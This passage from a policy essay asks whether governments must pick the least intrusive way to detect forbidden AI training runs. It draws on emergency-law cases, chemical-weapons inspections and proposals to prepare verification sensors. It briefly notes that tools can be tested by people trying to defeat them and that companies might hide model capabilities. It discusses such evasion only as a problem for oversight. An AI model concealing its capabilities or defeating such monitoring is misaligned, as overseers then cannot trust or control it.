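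A defender of the priority premise could avoid this choice by arguing that the government should use every measure at once. In the earlier example, the mild combination of a privacy-preserving check and an electricity meter caught 97.5% of forbidden runs and full inspection caught 97%, but inspectors might still catch a run that the other two miss. This justifies adding inspectors only if they would prevent more danger than they created. If they added a one-in-100,000 chance of permanent dictatorship and removed a one-in-200,000 chance of extinction, someone who cared only about humanity's future should leave them out.

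The argument's other effects depend on how effective a milder measure must be. On the strict reading, it must be as effective as the more intrusive one, so the government may already choose 97% detection over 95%, whether the danger is extinction or tax fraud. Existential stakes give it no further permission on this reading, although they may help it show that the intrusion is proportionate. Any claim that inspection is more effective must also account for the dangers that inspections create. Even an official who cares only about survival should want a thorough search for alternatives, because one of them may work better.

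On the threshold reading, legislators can reasonably demand more when more is at stake. They might require 90% detection for a rule against wasting electricity and 96% for one against runs that could kill everyone. The mild combination would meet even the higher standard, so the government would have to use it instead of full inspection if it were less intrusive. Someone who accepts the priority premise would raise the threshold to the highest rate that any measure can achieve, and the threshold reading would then give the same results as the strict reading.

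The trade-off reading changes most. Earlier, inspection passed if 0.02 × *N* × *H* was at least as large as *I*, the extra intrusion. Here *N* is 0.01 attempts a year, and *H* is a 10% chance of eight billion deaths, or 800 million expected deaths. The product is the 160,000 expected deaths calculated above. Under the priority premise, *I* could never outweigh that number, or even a single expected death. Without the premise, officials have to weigh the two, and they should first subtract *D*, the extra expected harm that the inspections themselves cause. Inspection then passes only if

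0.02 × *N* × *H* − *D* ≥ *I*.

If the inspections carry a one-in-50,000 annual chance of something as bad as eight billion deaths, *D* is also 160,000, and even a trivial extra intrusion would be too much.

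## Emergencies and the duty to prepare less intrusive measures

Long before anyone claimed that AI was extremely dangerous, governments sought exceptional powers against terrorism, epidemics and chemical weapons. Judges and diplomats had to decide whether officials still needed to look for milder measures. They have usually concluded that an emergency can justify harsher measures than normal times would, but only as far as the emergency requires them.

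### Measures "strictly required" by an emergency

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that binds more than 170 countries, lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency. Under Article 4, the emergency must threaten the life of the nation, the government must proclaim it officially, and its measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires.

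The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets that limit in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). The limit covers how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it restricts. A government that proves the emergency is real must still justify each specific measure. The committee thinks that even in a natural disaster or a major industrial accident, the ordinary power to restrict movement or assembly will generally be enough, so the government need not suspend those rights.

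Some rights, such as freedom from torture, stay in force in every emergency. Privacy is not one of them, so a government could suspend it to look for a dangerous training run. But if only large data centres could carry out the run, the emergency would not justify searching people's laptops.

Article 4 states the principle clearly but does little to enforce it. The treaty requires governments to notify other countries of an emergency, but the committee complains that they have sometimes failed to do so. China, one of the two leading AI powers, has signed the treaty but never ratified it. In practice, a national court is more likely to stop an excessive measure.

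### The Belmarsh detainees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government declared an emergency under a similar clause in the European Convention on Human Rights. Parliament took two weeks to pass a law that let ministers detain without trial foreigners they suspected of terrorism but could not deport, for instance because the suspects might face torture at home. The government detained sixteen people, several of them in Belmarsh prison in London. The detainees were free to leave the country if another would take them.

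The European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) recounts the December 2004 ruling on the detention power by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. By eight votes to one, the judges accepted that there was an emergency, although the government had no evidence that a particular attack was imminent. A majority still rejected the power as disproportionate. It did not cover British suspects, who were also part of the threat, and it could be used against people linked to groups that had nothing to do with the emergency. Lord Bingham also found it hard to reconcile the claim that a suspect was dangerous with leaving him free to move to France and continue plotting there.

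Bingham also pointed to the milder conditions imposed on one detainee released on bail, who had to stay at home, wear an electronic tag, telephone a security company five times a day and do without a computer or mobile phone. Bingham could not see why such conditions, strictly enforced, would fail to prevent terrorism. The ruling did not itself free anyone, because British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament. In 2005, however, Parliament replaced detention with control orders that imposed similar conditions.

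The ruling suggests that a government could declare an AI emergency before a catastrophe was imminent, but would still have to show that its measures fitted the danger. If it called secret training runs a threat to humanity and then let companies ship their chips to a country with no checks, it would make the mistake Bingham identified. The American order of June 2026 barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models has a similar weakness, because Americans can also misuse them.

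The ruling applies less clearly to monitoring. Detention without trial is far harsher than inspecting a data centre, so judges might give officials more freedom over inspections. Bingham could also cite a suspect already living under the milder conditions, but nobody has yet relied on electrical sensors to monitor a hostile government's data centre.

### Phone tracking in Israel

In March 2020 the Israeli government authorised its internal security service, the Shin Bet, to use phone data to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The Supreme Court of Israel ruled on the first challenges on 26 April, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020). According to the Library of Congress (2020), the judges required the government to base the tracking on legislation. By two votes to one, they also required a special procedure before the Health Ministry could give the Shin Bet the names of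 infected journalists. Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, thought it remarkable that judges were willing, in the middle of the pandemic, to stop what the government called a key safety programme.

That ruling mainly concerned who could authorise the tracking. Parliament then passed a law, and in March 2021 the court considered how far the tracking could go. *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva, reports that six of seven judges held that the government could no longer give the Shin Bet unlimited authorisation. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) adds that the judges left the law standing but limited the cases it covered and required clear criteria. From then on, the Shin Bet could track a patient's contacts only if the patient refused to cooperate with human contact tracers or reported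 no contacts.

The alternatives had improved by then. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Shin Bet's involvement had fallen from 40–60% of the time to 10%, and that a senior member of parliament had hoped to replace its tracking with a phone app. COVID-19 was still dangerous in March 2021, but it had become much harder to argue that only a secret service could trace infections.

Of the court cases, this one most resembles pervasive monitoring of AI users, because most of the people whose phones the Shin Bet tracked had done nothing wrong. It also shows that in an emergency, governments tend to use whatever already exists. The Shin Bet already had a tracking system, built to fight terrorism, while the Health Ministry still had to recruit and train enough contact tracers.

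Israeli officials could count infections every day and compare how many contacts each method found. A government that monitors AI to prevent a single catastrophe will have no such data, so it would have to stage forbidden training runs and see which measures detected them.

### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike the two court cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, involves rival governments checking each other. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the treaty's executive council can block it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Although the inspectors would be looking for weapons that could kill thousands of people, they must use the least intrusive methods that let them do the job effectively and on time. Where possible, they start with the least intrusive procedures they consider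 acceptable and move to more intrusive ones only if necessary.

The treaty also lets the inspected country protect its secrets. Its officials may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random. They may also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. A pharmaceutical company could then show that it was not making nerve gas while keeping the recipe for its new drug secret. An electrical sensor that sends only an alarm would give an AI company similar protection.

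The rule is a good model for an AI treaty, since rival states agreed to it despite the danger of the weapons. But no challenge inspection has ever taken place, so nobody knows whether inspectors who followed it would catch a government that was hiding something.

The procedure gives the inspected country up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. This part would need to change for AI, because chemicals can leave traces for weeks but an operator could erase a training run in minutes. AI inspectors would need records that the operator could not alter, such as the fingerprints of network traffic that Cankaya proposes.

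### When the milder measure is not ready

Officials can choose only among measures that exist. A sensor that won't be reliable until 2029 can't detect a forbidden training run in 2027, however little it would intrude. The least restrictive means test can therefore permit a harsh measure now and forbid the same measure later, even if the danger stays the same.

In the example from David (in Somerville), a treaty to pause training might close data centres only until better verification was ready. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a more detailed account for the United States. The government could order a pause almost immediately by requiring AI companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which the group considers a stopgap. Once auditors were in place, the government could switch to a milder rule, under which companies would use perhaps 70% of their compute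 for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, and could use the rest as they liked.

A pause between rival countries would be harsher without preparation. Neither government would trust the other's auditors, so each might have to turn off most of its AI chips for a time. If engineers had already fitted equipment to verify that the chips were running only finished models, the chips could continue to serve hospitals and businesses.

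To illustrate what preparation could be worth, suppose such equipment takes two years to develop and install, and closing the data centres costs $1 trillion a year (both figures are invented). If engineers start when the emergency begins, the closure lasts two years and costs $2 trillion. If they start 18 months earlier, it lasts six months and costs $500 billion. Even at a 10% chance of such an emergency, the head start is worth $150 billion on average.

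A government that closes data centres because it has no alternative should reopen them once a good enough check is ready, even if the closure was justified when it began.

### The case for preparing now

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that society might then need the option to slow AI development. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools to slow everyone down together do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

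The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and that wording probably helped attract signatories who disagree about how great the danger is. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

The letter supports a duty to prepare milder measures, though it does not mention privacy or the least restrictive means test. thezvi argues that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to coordinate by much worse means. Someone who cares more about civil liberties than about AI risk therefore also has a reason to want these measures prepared. Without them, a frightened government might read everyone's data.

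*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, although it opposes strict regulation for now. Winter and Bullock assume there is a real chance that AI will transform society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. They therefore argue that governments should prepare by requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, improving security and hiring experts. This takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They expect better-informed governments to need less heavy-handed measures in an emergency.

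That seems right, but information alone will not always be enough. Suppose officials learn from a whistleblower that a company is planning a forbidden training run, but don't learn which company. If nobody has built reliable sensors, officials may have to choose between closing every large data centre and reading everything that runs there. Preparation should therefore include building verification tools and paying people to try to defeat them. AI Futures Project recommends developing network taps and other hardware for a future international agreement, and testing its domestic proposals now.

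Preparation can also be dangerous. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that officials who have new tools will start finding reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should oversee the new agencies, and that most of their proposals would be hard to abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could use to punish its opponents.

The Shin Bet's tracking system supports this caution, since the government used a counterterrorism tool to track ordinary patients. Governments should therefore prefer to stockpile tools that can do only one job, such as electrical sensors, and avoid building databases of everyone's conversations with chatbots.

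### When a government has failed to prepare

If officials neglect milder measures for years, a harsh one may eventually be the only one left. In *Cause for coercion*, Smith (2024) asks whether they may then use it. The paper starts from Richard Coker's history of tuberculosis in New York, where officials ignored rising infections and expert advice in a futile attempt to save money, and later detained patients they considered uncooperative.

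Smith argues that such neglect makes coercion objectionable but does not always rule it out. For example, a hospital might neglect vaccination, better ventilation and screening at the door, even though these could have controlled a virus. Once an epidemic is under way, a ban on visitors may be the only measure that can still work in time, and forbidding it would make the patients suffer for the managers' failure.

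The philosopher Daniel Schwartz objects that necessity depends on earlier choices too. In his example, someone deliberately destroys her own escape route and then has to kill an attacker to survive. Schwartz thinks she has violated the necessity condition whatever she does next, but he does not conclude that she must let herself be killed. Smith applies the same reasoning to governments. They may sometimes use a harsh measure, but they are still to blame for making it necessary.

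This is a sensible position, although the hospital example is less one-sided than it looks. The visitors are no more to blame for the managers' failure than the patients are. Likewise, a government's failure to develop sensors is not the fault of the customers whose data an inspector would read, or of the people a dangerous AI might kill. The neglect gives no reason to favor either group, so officials still have to compare the two harms.

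A government's failure to prepare milder measures should affect what it owes people afterwards. If it has to close a data centre because it never paid for a trial of sensors, it could compensate the hospital that relied on the data centre and begin the trial at once. Its written comparison of alternatives should also explain why no milder measure is ready and what officials did to prepare one. This would fill a gap that Smith identifies in the least restrictive means test, which normally covers only the options available today and so lets officials benefit from their own delay.

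Governments could hardly claim that they had no warning about the need for AI verification. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls it an "orphaned problem", meaning that influential people noticed it but nobody took charge of solving it. Companies may share the blame for this neglect. Smith points out that people who oppose both coercion and the milder measures that would make it unnecessary seem to oppose the goal itself. An AI company that rejects inspectors should therefore be willing to let engineers test sensors in its data centres.

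### Expiry dates and reviews

If a harsh measure is acceptable only until something milder is ready, somebody has to check regularly whether that has happened. An expiry date is the simplest way to force a review, but it often achieves little. The British detention power lapsed after fifteen months unless Parliament renewed it, and then needed renewal every year. Parliament had renewed it twice by the time the House of Lords ruled against it. The EU has also extended its temporary rules on scanning messages past their original deadline.

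Politicians are tempted to renew a power because they may get the blame for the next attack if they let it lapse, while few voters will notice an unnecessary renewal. If Parliament had a 90% chance of renewing a power each year, the power would still have a 59% chance of surviving five annual votes.

A better law would tie renewal to progress on alternatives. Suppose legislators let inspectors read workloads for a year. They could require the agency to pay for an independent trial of sensors during that time, and end the inspectors' access 90 days after the sensors met the 95% standard, for instance by catching 59 out of 59 disguised training runs. If the sensors failed, legislators could renew the power, but they would have to vote on it after seeing the results. The agency would also have less reason to neglect the sensors to keep its inspectors.

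Some protection may still be needed after a harsh measure ends. AI Futures Project warns that large amounts of unused compute could build up during an international slowdown and cause very rapid progress if the agreement behind it collapsed. A law that closes data centres should therefore let them reopen under a milder check rather than expire on a fixed date.

### Waiting for better tools

Critics of preparation worry that it will replace action. In 2023 the US Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI, mostly behind closed doors. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said afterwards that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" when the country needed enforceable law. An AI company could also use verification to stall, by supporting research into better sensors and opposing every rule until the sensors were perfect.

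Some people think preparation alone is no longer enough. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, criticised "Pacing the Frontier" for understating the danger and making it sound as if ordinary security measures could solve the problem. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the letter. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the leading companies to agree immediately on a framework for slowing down together.

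The timing may be tight. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated in 2025 that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The median estimates of AI Futures Project's members for when AI will completely take over software engineering fall between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but all support trying a moderate slowdown. They warn that governments that wait for that milestone may change their minds, or may not agree that it has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous ones.

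A tool that doesn't exist yet is not an alternative under the least restrictive means test, so people who cite future tools as a reason to do nothing today are misusing the test. Officials also don't have to try every milder measure first. Smith rejects that requirement for epidemics because people could die while officials tried a measure they had good reason to expect would fail.

Doing nothing can also do far more harm than choosing the wrong check. In the last section's invented figures, the annual risk of extinction is one in 1,000 with no check, one in 20,000 with the privacy-preserving check and about one in 33,000 with full inspection. Going without any check for a year therefore adds almost fifty times as much risk as using the privacy-preserving check instead of full inspection. If the privacy-preserving check were two years away and the danger were already present, this would be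 a strong argument for full inspection in the meantime, unless the inspections themselves created a comparable danger.

Governments can make indefinite delay harder by deciding in advance when they will act. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, policymakers would give it incentives to move resources to other work, such as spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies might try to hide their models' capabilities, so someone independent should measure those capabilities.

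The same law could give engineers a deadline for finishing the milder tools. If AI crossed the threshold before the tools were ready, officials would use the least intrusive measure that worked at the time, then replace it with the milder tools once the engineers had finished them.
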